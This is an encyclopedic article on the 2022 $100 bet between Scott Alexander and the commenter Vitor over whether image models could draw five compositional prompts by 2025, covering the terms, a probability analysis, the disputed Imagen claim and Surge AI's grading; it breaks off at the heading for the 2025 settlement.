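# Vitor and the bet with Scott Alexander on image-model compositionality

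## The June 2022 exchange and the terms of the bet

Vitor is a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog. He argues there against short AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach a given level, usually human level) and high doom estimates (how likely someone thinks AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe). In June 2022 the two bet $100 on whether image models, AI systems that produce pictures from a written prompt, could correctly draw a handful of awkward scenes three years later. Three months after the bet, Alexander announced that he had won, but he backed down when outside graders disagreed. He won in 2025.

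The scenes were awkward because they tested compositionality, which means giving each object in a description the right properties and position. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026), a survey, treats this as the most basic part of following instructions and gives the example of a red cube to the left of a blue sphere. A model that cannot reliably draw this has failed, even if its pictures look good.

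DALL-E 2, which OpenAI had unveiled in April 2022, drew handsome pictures but failed in this way. Alexander's September 2022 Astral Codex Ten post, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, shows its attempts at a red sphere on a blue cube, with a yellow pyramid to the right, all on a green table. Most of the requested elements appeared, and the sphere was on the cube more often than chance would predict, but the model mixed up which colours and positions belonged to which objects. Alexander had met the same problem earlier, when he tried to use DALL-E 2 to design stained-glass windows on the virtues of rationality. One window needed a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Some of the results were ordinary pictures of a library with a stained-glass window in it, and one was what he called "a half-human, half-raven abomination".

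More systematic tests from the same months support his view. Conwell and Ullman (2022), in *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, wrote 75 simple prompts using 15 relations such as "in", "under" and "pushing", collected 18 DALL-E 2 images for each, and asked 169 people which images matched. On average, people judged about 22% of the images to match their prompts. DALL-E 2 could easily draw a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. Conwell and Ullman suspected that it succeeded at the first because its training data had many pictures of spoons in cups, not because it understood "in".

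The text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers that steer the picture, is probably part of the explanation. DALL-E 2 relied on CLIP, a network OpenAI had trained to judge how well a picture and a caption match. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced DALL-E 2, reports that the model did worse than OpenAI's earlier GLIDE model on "a red cube on top of a blue cube". Ramesh and colleagues guessed that CLIP's numbers do not explicitly tie a property to its object. Consistent with this, DALL-E 2 often swapped the colours of two objects when it rebuilt existing pictures from those numbers alone.

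If that diagnosis is right, a better text encoder should help a lot. A few weeks before the bet, *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan and colleagues, 2022) reported that enlarging the text encoder of Google's Imagen model improved the match between prompt and picture much more than enlarging the part that generates the image.

### The comment thread

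Alexander ended his stained-glass post by guessing that a slightly better language model would fix most of the errors, which he declined to call inherent to AI art. He expected them "to go away with a few months of future research".

Vitor asked in the comments why Alexander was so confident. Vitor thought that following such prompts required a world model, an internal representation of what things in the world are like and how they behave, and that systems like DALL-E had none. "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," Vitor wrote, meaning that only a system with general, human-level intelligence could do it. Vitor also brought up Alexander's 2020 prediction that language models would reach 100 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in about two years, which they had not. Vitor offered to bet and asked for ideas on how to make the disagreement testable.

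Alexander replied that he had called the 2020 figure irresponsible at the time, and that a model with 10 trillion parameters now existed. (A later comment objected that such models are not dense networks like GPT, so their parameter counts make them seem more impressive than they are.) His main argument was about scaling, which means improving a model by adding parameters, data and computing power, without a fundamentally new design. People had claimed that only general intelligence could fix flaws such as bad arithmetic in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. According to Alexander, newer models had fixed nearly all of these flaws, and "you really do just need scale".

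Alexander then offered to bet Vitor $100, or another sum if Vitor preferred, that an AI would produce the raven picture before 2025. He chose the date as a compromise, later than his own estimate of a few months but probably earlier than the arrival of general intelligence, which Vitor seemed to be waiting for.

Vitor wanted a day or two to consider whether the test "really addresses the core issue for me". Vitor then agreed to it, but thought one prompt was too few and asked for three successes out of five, on prompts of similar complexity in different domains, with different ways of stacking concepts on top of each other. Vitor suggested as an example two interacting objects with two relevant properties each. Alexander wrote five prompts and a set of rules, which Vitor accepted with "Ok, you're on!"

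### The final terms

On 1 June 2025, Alexander and Vitor would give these prompts to the best image model of the day:

1. a woman in a library, a raven on her shoulder with a key in its mouth (as a stained glass picture)
2. a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat (as an oil painting)
3. a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert (as digital art)
4. an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick (as a 3D render)
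5. a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball (as pixel art)

For each prompt, the model would make ten images, the number DALL-E 2 produced by default. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images had the scene "correct in every particular". Otherwise Vitor would win. The loser would pay $100, and Alexander would announce the result on the blog either way.

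Alexander could decide which model counted as the best. If neither of them could use it, they could ask someone with access to run the prompts. If that failed, they would look at the developer's public demonstrations, which Alexander described as "rigged", and see whether they could agree that one side was obviously right. Otherwise, no money would change hands. They named Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, to judge disputes over the images, with Cassander as the substitute. If both declined, they would work something out.

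The terms did not provide for an early win or for replacing the humans in the prompts with robots, and both omissions caused trouble within three months.

The prompts fit Vitor's request only loosely. They cover five styles and five settings, but none has two objects with two properties each. The basketball prompt is fairly easy because it specifies only one colour, one place and one thing held. Since three successes were enough, Alexander could win without getting the raven picture that had started the argument.

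Even so, DALL-E 2 failed all five prompts. It came closest with the farmer, whom it put in front of the cathedral instead of inside. Alexander said he would allow this one if he were being kind, but he scored DALL-E 2 at 0 out of 5. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, he recalls that the fox prompt produced astronauts wearing the lipstick themselves and, in one case, a creature that was half fox and half astronaut.

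### What the terms measure

The rules set a strict standard for a correct image but don't require the model to meet it often.

Suppose a model gets each image right with probability r, independently of the other images and regardless of the prompt. It passes a prompt if at least one of the ten images is right, which has probability P = 1 − (1 − r)^10. Alexander wins the bet if the model passes at least three of the five prompts, which has probability 10P³(1 − P)² + 5P⁴(1 − P) + P⁵. If the model gets 10% of images right, P = 1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65, and Alexander has about a 77% chance of winning.

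| Chance that one image is right | Chance of passing a prompt | Chance of winning the bet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

The break-even point is a success rate of just under 7%, or one good image in fifteen. With a single image per prompt, the 10% model would have won less than 1% of the time. If the rules had required all ten images to be right, a model with a 90% success rate would still have lost about three times out of four.

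Requiring an image to be "correct in every particular" makes the bet harder to win, but less so than one might expect. If a scene has five details and a model gets each one right 63% of the time, independently, about 10% of its images will have all five right. So a model that gets more than a third of the details wrong could still be a clear favourite to meet the terms.

Vitor's amendment from one prompt to three out of five makes the result less dependent on luck, which helps whichever side is already more likely to win. If each try has a 10% chance of success, the amendment raises Alexander's chance of winning from 65% (the chance of passing any single prompt in ten tries) to 77%. At 5%, it lowers his chance from 40% to 32%.

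In tests of AI systems that write code, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called "pass@k". The bet used this kind of measure, with k = 10. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) notes that the standard estimate of pass@k assumes independent attempts. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats at least one success in three tries as a sign of capability and three successes in three as a sign of reliability. The models it covers score two to three times lower on the reliability measure.

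In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) tried fourteen deliberately hard prompts with ten images each, the same number as in the bet. At least one image was fully right for five of the prompts, but all ten were never right for any prompt. A model that passes five prompts in fourteen would score zero on a set of five about one time in nine, so Alexander's prompts were perhaps a little harder than theirs, but the samples are too small to be sure. They thought the proper measure depends on the use. An illustrator can pick the best of ten images and discard the other nine, while AI for safety-critical work has to meet a much higher standard. Vitor's original claim was about "truly solving" the problem, which sounds closer to the safety-critical standard, but Vitor accepted terms that fit the illustrator's case.

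The 77% estimate assumes that every prompt is equally hard. Conwell and Ullman found that people accepted 87% of the images for "a child touching a bowl" but only 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana", even though both prompts use the same relation. A model with a 25% success rate on two of the bet's prompts and zero on the other three would also average 10%, but it could never win. The estimate also treats the ten images for each prompt as independent attempts, which is doubtful. Marcus and colleagues noticed that the ten images for any one caption shared a single artistic style, even when the caption did not ask for one, so a batch of ten may vary less than ten separate attempts. Both problems make the bet harder to win than the estimate implies, though a model could still win without being reliable.

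### Who is wearing the top hat?

A reader in the thread raised a different problem with the prompts, some of which are grammatically ambiguous. In the second, either the cat or the man looking at it could be wearing the top hat. In the fourth, the lipstick could belong to the fox or the astronaut. The reader asked whether a model would get credit for the less conventional reading, and gave some sillier examples, such as a library with a mouth.

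Linguists call this an attachment ambiguity, which means the sentence does not settle which earlier word a phrase belongs to. In *Is the Elephant Flying?*, Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022) built a collection of 1,200 ambiguous prompts for image models. One of them, "The girl hits the boy holding a birthday cake", has the same structure as the cat and fox prompts, and either child could be holding the cake. In *CCG Diffusion*, Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026) show that Sana, a recent image model, still has this problem. When prompted with "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", it gives the telescope to the boy whichever reading the user has in mind. The user cannot indicate the intended structure, because the words are the same in both cases.

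Alexander clearly meant the cat to have the hat and the fox to have the lipstick, and most English speakers would probably read the prompts that way, since each phrase directly follows the animal. But the reader makes a good point about common sense. Men wear top hats and cats don't, so someone relying on knowledge of the world might well put the hat on the man. This also makes the prompts a useful test, because a model that puts things where they usually go will get them wrong. However, an astronaut in lipstick may come either from a model that failed to parse the sentence or from one that parsed it the other way, and the image would look the same in both cases.

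The terms do not define the correct reading of the prompts, so Gwern would have had to decide it in a dispute. Neither side could add a clarifying sentence, because the wording of the prompts was part of the bet. Such a sentence might not have helped. When Mehrabi and colleagues added clarifications to their prompts, images matched the intended meaning more often overall, but for some kinds of ambiguity, including phrases like "with a green plate", the clarification could make the results worse.

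## Vitor's arguments against fast AI timelines and high doom estimates

Only a few comments on these subjects are certainly Vitor's, all from the June 2022 thread. In them, Vitor argued for an explanation of why image models fail and complained about Alexander's record as a forecaster. Vitor gave no date for human-level AI or probability of catastrophe, and didn't discuss superintelligence or takeoff (how fast AI would move from human level to far beyond it). Vitor also didn't appeal to a background in computer science.

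### From the raven to general intelligence

Vitor argued that producing the raven picture required a world model and was therefore AI-complete. Vitor saw "this exact failure mode" in language models as well as DALL-E, and said language models did well only when a request gave them plenty of freedom, as with poetry or fanciful stories without much internal logic.

The remark about language models matters because Alexander expected a slightly better language model to fix the pictures. If language models have the same defect, attaching a better one to an image generator won't help much.

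Vitor's argument is missing a step between "needs a world model" and "AI-complete". To draw a raven with a key in its mouth, a system has to know roughly what ravens and keys look like and how a beak holds things, which is far less than everything a human knows. Vitor could answer that a prompt can describe anything, so a system that handled every prompt would need to know about everything. This is a reasonable defence of the claim about "truly solving" the problem, but it gives much weaker support to a claim about five particular scenes.

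"AI-complete" is also less precise than it sounds. Computer scientists modelled the term on "NP-complete", a label for certain problems in complexity theory. They can prove that a fast method for any NP-complete problem would give fast methods for a large class of problems. Nobody has a comparable proof that a system able to draw foxes in lipstick could also do everything else a person can. Calling the task AI-complete is a judgement about its difficulty, and the obvious way to refute it is to build a system that does the task without being generally intelligent.

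### Cause and forecast

Vitor claimed that the failures occurred because image models had no world model, and he predicted that they would not be solved without general AI. Either could be right without the other. Image models might lack a world model and then acquire one through ordinary scaling, or the failures might have a mundane cause that engineers still fail to fix for decades.

People offered several more mundane explanations in 2022. Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the text encoder failed to tie properties to objects. Gwern, in *image scaling works*, blamed the wider design of DALL-E 2, known as unCLIP, which converts the prompt into CLIP's representation of an image and then draws a picture from that. The original DALL-E and some much smaller models seemed to do better at some of the same things, such as spelling words inside a picture. If so, the trouble with spelling was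 peculiar to DALL-E 2. Gwern suspected that unCLIP had also made compositionality worse, but admitted not fully understanding why.

Surge AI, a data-labelling company, compared DALL-E to a "bag-of-words" model, which registers the words in a prompt but ignores how they fit together. Such a model would treat "a spoon on a cup" and "a cup on a spoon" as the same prompt. The comparison describes DALL-E's errors well but doesn't explain why it makes them.

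The simplest failures fit these explanations better than they fit Vitor's. Putting a red cube on a blue cube takes hardly any knowledge of the world, and in the prompts with the lipstick and the cat's top hat, such knowledge may even be a handicap. Vitor could reply that this is only knowledge of what usually appears together, and that a system with a real world model would represent the fox and the lipstick as separate things it could combine freely. That's fair, but then "lacks a world model" comes close to meaning "can't combine things correctly", which is the failure it was supposed to explain.

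Pictures alone are weak evidence about the cause of the errors. If replacing only the text encoder eliminated them, that would favour the mundane explanation, and the finding by Saharia and colleagues that a larger text encoder helped Imagen most points the same way. But a larger language model may also contain a better model of the world, so Vitor could cite the same result in his favour. For a more direct test, researchers could check whether the system's internal activity represents who is holding what, and whether altering that representation changes the picture to match. Finding such a representation in a model that still mixed up the details of its prompts would be strong evidence against Vitor's diagnosis.

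The forecast is easier to test, because it is wrong if a system without general intelligence can draw the scenes. In June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o drew all five. Hardly anyone would say GPT-4o matched humans across all kinds of tasks, so prompts of this difficulty were not AI-complete, whatever had caused the earlier failures.

"Truly solving" the problem could mean something harder. In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander reports asking GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper with a specified headline, while a raven on its shoulder held a key in its mouth. The image wasn't quite right. Alexander suspected a limit like human working memory, as if the model had to draw the whole scene after hearing the description once. He admitted he couldn't prove this and that the analogy is awkward, because the model can access the prompt throughout. He expected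 the problem to go away once models could draw part of a picture, check it against the prompt and continue.

That failure is compatible with a version of Vitor's claim about arbitrarily complicated prompts, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a similar argument. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, he accepted that Alexander had strong grounds for claiming the bet but disputed that AI had mastered compositionality. However, this version of the claim has no natural point at which a model would count as having succeeded. People also lose track of long descriptions unless they can reread them and correct their work, so a fair comparison would have to let the model do the same.

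Alexander rejects the distinction between pattern matching and real understanding on which the argument rests. He thinks that systems move from matching shallow patterns to matching deeper ones, and that people call it "real understanding" when the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. If he is right, a model can have a partial world model that improves with scale, and the lack of a complete one in 2022 is little evidence of how long models will take to master any particular task. He thinks humans are still far ahead in what he calls mental agency, but he regards this too as a difference of degree.

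### Do language models need vague requests?

Alexander answered the point about language models a few days after the thread, in *My Bet* (2022). He took nine prompts that Marcus had used to show the weaknesses of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and gave them to the newest version of GPT-3. GPT-2 had failed all nine. The newer model got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly the answers are marked. For example, when adding one trophy to two, GPT-2 had got five, while the newer model got three. On six further prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, Alexander gave the newer version four and a half points. It now correctly answered that clothes left at the dry cleaner's and not yet collected are still there.

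He also tried a similar example alongside each prompt, in case OpenAI had patched the published ones by hand, and found no sign that it had. The test was small, though, and Alexander graded it himself.

Two of the remaining errors are more interesting than the score because the model did better when Alexander made the request less vague, which is the reverse of what Vitor described. One prompt described someone leaving their keys in a pub and going home, then asked the model to continue from "My keys are now". The model put the keys in a purse, which is fine as a continuation of a story, since "now" suggests that the keys have moved. When Alexander rephrased the prompt as a direct question, the model answered that the keys were on the table in the bar. In the other case, the model first had a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speak fluent Spanish, but answered English when he asked for the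 person's most likely first language.

Alexander acknowledged that this doesn't refute Vitor's underlying idea. He compared it to improving ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Someone could stop ELIZA from replying "Hello" in the middle of a long conversation, and a critic could still say that it had nothing like human intelligence. But he complained that each failure people offered as evidence of a deep deficiency disappeared within a year or two.

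Another reader in the thread had a narrower worry, that bigger language models might just get better at inventing things, because they learn to produce plausible text as a novelist does. If asked for a link to a real web page, a model might make up a convincing address. This reader thought that models would have to be designed or trained specifically not to invent before they could write reliable non-fiction.

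The reader's point has held up better than Vitor's. Developers did go on to train language models on problems with checkable answers, and much of the later progress in mathematics and programming came from that training as well as from scale, so Alexander's "you really do just need scale" was too simple. But Vitor's claim that these models are good only at vague requests is false of the models of late 2026. AI systems have now proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. Those proofs had to be exact, and a computer checked every step.

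### The 100 trillion parameters

Vitor also argued that Alexander's 2020 forecast of 100 trillion parameters in about two years had been naive. Vitor introduced this with "Not to toot my own horn", which suggests Vitor had disagreed at the time.

The figure of 100 trillion parameters was a rough marker for brain-sized models. In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, Alexander gives it as the "irresponsible" answer to how many parameters the human brain has. The responsible answer, he says, is that brains don't map neatly onto artificial networks and nobody knows how to do the calculation.

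Two years was not an absurd guess for reaching 100 trillion parameters. GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters in February 2019, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020, more than a hundredfold increase in fifteen months. At that pace, the further increase of about 570-fold to 100 trillion would have taken less than two years. But two models are little evidence of a trend, and a hundredfold increase costs much less when the starting model is small.

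Alexander wouldn't have been surprised if models reached 100 trillion parameters within what could still fairly be called "about two years". Vitor hadn't heard of the 10-trillion-parameter model Alexander mentioned, asked for a link, and conceded that it would make the prediction "too close for comfort". The objection that such models weren't dense came after Vitor had asked about them on DSL (Data Secrets Lox, a forum popular with Alexander's readers).

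In a dense network, every parameter helps process every token (a word or piece of one). The usual sparse design, called a mixture of experts, divides part of the network into many blocks, the "experts", and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. If the network has s shared parameters and n experts of e parameters each, and the router picks k experts per token, the network has s + ne parameters in total but uses only s + ke of them for each token.

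Suppose a model has 10 billion shared parameters and 100 experts of 1 billion each, and two experts process each word. It has 110 billion parameters in total and uses 12 billion per word. With 1,000 experts, the total rises to 1.01 trillion, but each word still uses 12 billion, so the advertised size grows about ninefold while the computation per word barely changes. The additional experts can still be useful because they store more knowledge and can specialise, but a sparse model generally performs worse than a dense one with the same total number of parameters.

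Alexander did not name the model he meant in his reply. It was probably M6-10T, a sparse model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The largest well-known dense language model at the time was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters.

| Model size in mid-2022 | Growth since GPT-3 | Share of the way to 100 trillion (log scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 trillion (sparse) | 57 times | 64% |
| 540 billion (dense) | 3 times | 18% |

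The log scale is a generous way to score this kind of forecast, since it counts each multiplication by ten as an equal step. Even so, accepting Vitor's objection reduces the progress towards the forecast from nearly two thirds of the way to hardly any. The dense figure is the right one because the prediction concerned "GPT-like" models, at least in Vitor's wording. No developer announced a dense language model anywhere near 100 trillion parameters in 2022 or 2023 either, so Vitor clearly won this part of the argument.

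It is much less clear that the forecasting error is evidence about how fast AI was improving. Alexander mentioned Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from March 2022, as a reason parameter counts might now grow more slowly. With 70 billion parameters and much more training text, Chinchilla outperformed DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about the same amount of training compute. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data they used. Once they knew this, they could improve a model a great deal without making it larger, so someone who had forecast the parameter count badly might still have forecast the abilities well.

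### From pictures to timelines and doom

If drawing the scenes required general AI, the chance of success by June 2025 could be no higher than the chance of general AI by then. Anyone who shared Vitor's premise and expected general AI to take decades would therefore bet against success, even if they knew little about image models.

The reverse inference is weaker. Good pictures arrived without general AI, so the premise was wrong, but someone who expected general AI in 2060 could drop the premise and keep the date. They would lose a reason for the date and some confidence in their judgment of which tasks need general intelligence. The loss of confidence could matter more, because many arguments for long timelines rely on the same judgment.

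The world-model argument is even less relevant to doom estimates. At most, it would make a catastrophe less likely in the years before AI systems acquire the missing ability. It has no bearing on whether people could control such systems afterwards, and most high doom estimates rest on the fear that people couldn't.

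## The September 2022 claim that Imagen had won, and the dispute over it

By the time Alexander and Vitor made their bet, Google had announced two competitors to DALL-E 2, Imagen in May 2022 and Parti in June, but had released neither to the public. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 237*, Alexander asked for help testing some prompts on one of them "in order to resolve a bet". A reader who worked at Google got permission, ran the prompts and sent him ten images for each. Google didn't let Imagen draw people, so the prompts used robots instead of humans.

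Alexander announced in the September Astral Codex Ten post that he had won. By his count, Imagen passed three of the five prompts: the cat, the llama and the basketball. Parti passed two and got a third right in its eleventh image, one past the limit. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had announced in August, passed none. He forgot to test Midjourney, another new model, but a reader who tried it scored it at zero.

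Alexander took the result as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress are enough for compositionality gains", though he didn't claim that Imagen had mastered compositionality. He said he would be surprised if image models stopped improving at this level.

Because Google had announced Imagen before the bet, Alexander thought models had probably reached this level before he and Vitor agreed on the terms. He had written in his stained-glass post that some larger models might already have fixed the problem. If he was right, the result supports his view that the problem was tractable, but it is poor evidence about the speed of progress, because models didn't have to improve in the three months between the bet and the claim.

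### Was it scaling?

Imagen's text encoder was very different from DALL-E 2's. OpenAI had trained DALL-E 2's encoder, CLIP, to pick the right caption for each picture from a large batch. A batch rarely contained two captions that differed only in whether the fox or the astronaut was wearing the lipstick, so CLIP could usually pick the right one just by which words it contained. DALL-E 2 then had a hard time recovering anything missing from CLIP's single summary of the intended picture.

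Imagen used T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone by having it fill in missing stretches. Filling these in often requires tracking who is doing what to whom. Imagen also kept a separate set of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) in the prompt, and its image generator could use all of them at every step of producing the image.

Saharia and colleagues compared the two encoders inside Imagen. The encoders did about equally well on simple captions, but on a set of harder prompts, human raters preferred the images made with T5-XXL, both for quality and for how well they matched the prompt. Alexander's scores fit this pattern, but they add little evidence for it because he used so few prompts.

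| Model | Text encoder | Alexander's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP | 0/5 |
| Stable Diffusion | CLIP | 0/5 |
| Parti | Google's own, trained partly on text alone | 2/5 |
| Imagen | T5-XXL, trained on text alone | 3/5 |

Parti represents a picture as a sequence of tokens and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words, whereas the other three models start from random noise and remove it step by step. One Astral Codex Ten commenter was surprised that Imagen had beaten Parti, but decided that the gap was probably a coincidence, given how few images there were. That seems right, since Parti would have tied with Imagen if its eleventh image had come one place earlier.

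Imagen's lead over DALL-E 2 came from both scaling and design. Imagen's text encoder, T5-XXL, is many times larger than the CLIP text encoder used in DALL-E 2, and enlarging the encoder helped Imagen most. But the two encoders were also trained on different data, so comparing them can't separate the effect of size from that of training. Imagen's main image-generating network was smaller than DALL-E 2's, with about 2 billion parameters against 3.5 billion.

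In *My Bet*, Alexander had predicted a successor to DALL-E 2 that was "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". Imagen was instead a rival with a different design, which Google announced about a month after OpenAI unveiled DALL-E 2. It does count as "normal progress", but so would almost anything short of a scientific revolution. The difference in design matters less for Vitor's argument, because swapping one text encoder for another is far from building a general intelligence.

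Parti offers cleaner evidence for scaling than the comparison between Imagen and DALL-E 2. Google trained versions of Parti from 350 million to 20 billion parameters on the same basic design, and the largest follows detailed prompts much better than the smallest. Gwern also argued in 2022 that image generation was far from exhausting the gains from scale, and that developers could usefully spend ten times as much on computing. So Alexander had good reasons to expect scaling to help.

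### The llama, the farmer and the robots

Alexander published four of the ten images for each prompt, including the best one. Many readers disagreed with his score. Most accepted the cat, and several put the total at one or one and a half out of five.

Readers disputed whether the llama had a bell on its tail. One picture has a small object near the llama's rump, which they thought Alexander must have counted as the bell. They objected that it barely looked like one and that the plainly visible tail had nothing on it. One reader added that the llama itself looked robotic. If so, a property of the rider had spread to the animal, which is exactly the type of failure the bet was about.

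Alexander conceded that the figure with the basketball was only "sort of an attempt at a robot farmer", citing its little hat. He blamed the robot requirement, arguing that Imagen would have drawn a human farmer well enough if allowed to. Readers also complained that the cathedral was little more than an arch and that some of the balls were orange.

One reader defended Alexander by arguing that the bet was about composition, not about drawing farmers. This has some merit, because leaving out the overalls is a different mistake from putting them on the wrong figure. But the terms required the scene to be "correct in every particular", and a model that ignores the word "farmer" has also failed to combine it with the rest of the prompt.

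The robots may also have made the cat prompt easier, because pictures show top hats on men much more often than on robots. Readers tested this on other models and got mixed results. One made eight DALL-E 2 images of the robot version, and the robot wore the hat in every one. Another used DALL-E mini, a much weaker model, with a longer prompt that said explicitly that the cat was wearing the hat, and got two correct images out of nine with a robot in the prompt and none with a man.

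Even if the choice of word made no difference, both successes would fall in the robot batch about one time in four, so the number of correct images is weak evidence. The position of the hat is better evidence, because the man wore it in all nine of his images and the robot clearly wore it in only two. The swap probably helped DALL-E mini and could have helped Imagen too. But it plainly wasn't enough for DALL-E 2, so Imagen's success with the cat looks like a real improvement.

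Alexander has given two accounts of whether the bet allowed robots. In September 2022 he called them a "not-in-the-original-bet demand". In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, he wrote that some models refused to draw humans, "so we agreed that robots could stand in for humans". He doesn't date this agreement, but he mentions it before the Imagen claim. Neither the June 2022 terms nor *My Bet* mentions robots.

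The best evidence on the timing is a reply to the September post. Vitor almost certainly wrote it, since the writer says "I'm not conceding just yet" and discusses Alexander's "side of the bet". The writer was fairly sympathetic to the swap but suggested that they agree on new prompts "to get around the robot issue", which would make no sense if they had already agreed to allow robots. If they did agree to robots, they probably did so after the claim, which would mean the 2025 account has the order wrong.

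In the same reply, Vitor disputed both the farmer and the llama, pointing out that the only definite bell was in the rider's hand. Vitor also thought robots gave the model more leeway, because viewers will accept a robot holding a ball in positions no human could manage. The rule that one good image in ten was enough now seemed too lenient to Vitor, but Vitor was happy to keep to it.

Vitor already expected to lose, and described holding out as "dragging out the inevitable for a few months". This was a big change from June, when Vitor had called the problem AI-complete, meaning that solving it would take general AI, which hardly anyone expected within months. Yet Vitor said the images weren't enough to change Vitor's "fundamental view". Perhaps Vitor no longer thought these five prompts required general intelligence, but still thought that solving compositionality as a whole did.

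Other critics of the claim also expected Alexander to win in the end. One would have bet as much as possible on him at even odds. A commenter who signed as Emad from Stability AI expected models to manage all five prompts within three to six months, which proved far too optimistic.

### How much can five prompts show?

Marcus (2022), in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley’s Sharpest Minds?*, concentrated on the test itself. He compared the excitement to the case of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reacting to its trainer's face. He objected that five prompts were too few, that ten tries at each were too generous, and that Alexander had run several models and celebrated the one with the best score. (Marcus counted five models, but Alexander had tested only four.)

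The complaint about picking the best model is serious. A model that gets 5% of its images right has about a 32% chance of passing three of the five prompts. If four such models are tested and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.68⁴, or about 79%. The terms let Alexander choose which model counted as the best, but one reader sensibly proposed using the first run to choose a model and then running the prompts again on that model alone. This would bring a 5% model's chance of winning back down to 32%.

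Marcus would have preferred Winoground, a test with 1,600 items. A system has to match pictures with captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Humans scored about 90%, and no model did much better than chance. Winoground is a much more careful test than Alexander's five prompts, but it couldn't have settled the bet because it measures whether a system can match pictures to captions, not whether it can draw them. Marcus acknowledged that Alexander might have won the bet.

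Marcus also accused Google of giving a friendly writer special access while ignoring requests from sceptical scientists. In a reply reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Gary Marcus* page, Alexander said Google had not "snookered" him. He said he had begged for someone to run the prompts, and an employee had run them exactly as he asked. He accepted that Marcus had made useful points about how confident to be after five examples, but stood by his claim to have "some evidence". That is defensible as a claim about the direction of progress, but it doesn't show that the images met the bet's terms, which Vitor disputed.

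### Surge AI's graders

Edwin Chen had graders at his company, Surge AI, look at the images. The graders may not have had the highest-resolution copies, since Surge AI noted that lipstick on the fox might be visible at a higher resolution.

Some graders first tried to guess the prompt from a picture. In the sample of guesses Surge AI published, nobody mentioned lipstick on the fox, a bell on the llama's tail, a farmer or a cathedral. They described the raven as sitting on the robot's head, and took what was presumably meant to be the key for a cane, an umbrella or a doughnut.

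This prevents graders from talking themselves into seeing a bell because they know there should be one. But people leave things out when they describe a picture. Nobody guessed that the cat was in a factory, for example, yet most graders accepted the cat pictures once they knew the prompt. Surge AI presented the exercise as a bit of fun, and it is best treated as a check on the formal grading. Surge AI also had graders draw their own robot farmers in cathedrals to show what a clear success might look like.

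For the formal grading, ten people judged whether each image accurately represented its prompt. Then twenty people compared Imagen with DALL-E 2 on the same robot prompts on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had made each image.

| Prompt | Alexander's verdict on Imagen | Ten graders on Imagen's best image | Twenty graders' preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raven in library | Fail | Rejected | Imagen |
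| Cat in top hat | Pass | 9 of 10 accepted | Imagen, slightly |
| Llama with bell | Pass | 5 of 10 accepted | Imagen |
| Fox in lipstick | Fail | Rejected | DALL-E 2 |
| Farmer with basketball | Pass | Rejected | DALL-E 2, slightly |

The cat was a solid success. Seven of the ten graders also accepted two other images of it, so the result didn't depend on one lucky picture. The graders were about evenly split on the llama. Those who rejected its best image doubted that the round object was a bell, weren't sure that it was attached to the llama, or thought the rider looked more like a teenager than a child.

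Even with credit for the llama, Alexander would have had only two of the three successes he needed, so he needed the farmer as well. None of the ten graders thought that any of the robots looked like a farmer or was inside a cathedral, and most of the balls looked more orange than red. One of the twenty people in the comparison did see a robot in a cathedral with a red basketball, but agreed that it wasn't a farmer.

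Imagen beat DALL-E 2 by only three prompts to two, which is awkward for Alexander's larger point. On the fox prompt, one grader noted that only DALL-E 2 had put lipstick on any foxes, although Alexander had credited Imagen with knowing where the lipstick belonged. But the graders were also judging style, and some preferred DALL-E 2 because its pictures looked more like pixel art or a 3D render. The cat prompt was ambiguous, and graders who thought the robot should have the hat preferred DALL-E 2. The scores therefore understate how much better Imagen was at placing the hat, but they don't suggest a large general improvement in compositionality.

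Surge AI concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms and that the bet should continue. It expected future models to succeed soon and offered to raise the stakes. Its article says, without explanation, that Alexander stood to win $3,000. The figure is probably a mistake, since the June 2022 terms and Alexander's 2025 post both put the stake at $100.

Alexander accepted the verdict without taking the dispute to Gwern, the judge he and Vitor had named. In an open thread quoted on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Edwin Chen* page, he wrote that most people thought one or two of the images matched their prompts, not the three he had claimed. He withdrew the claim, added it to his public list of mistakes and apologised: "Sorry to Vitor and others." In 2025 he recalled having agreed to wait out the full three years, but at the time he wrote that he would return to the bet "sometime in or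 before 2025", which left him free to try again early.

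## Later image models and the settlement of the bet in 2025

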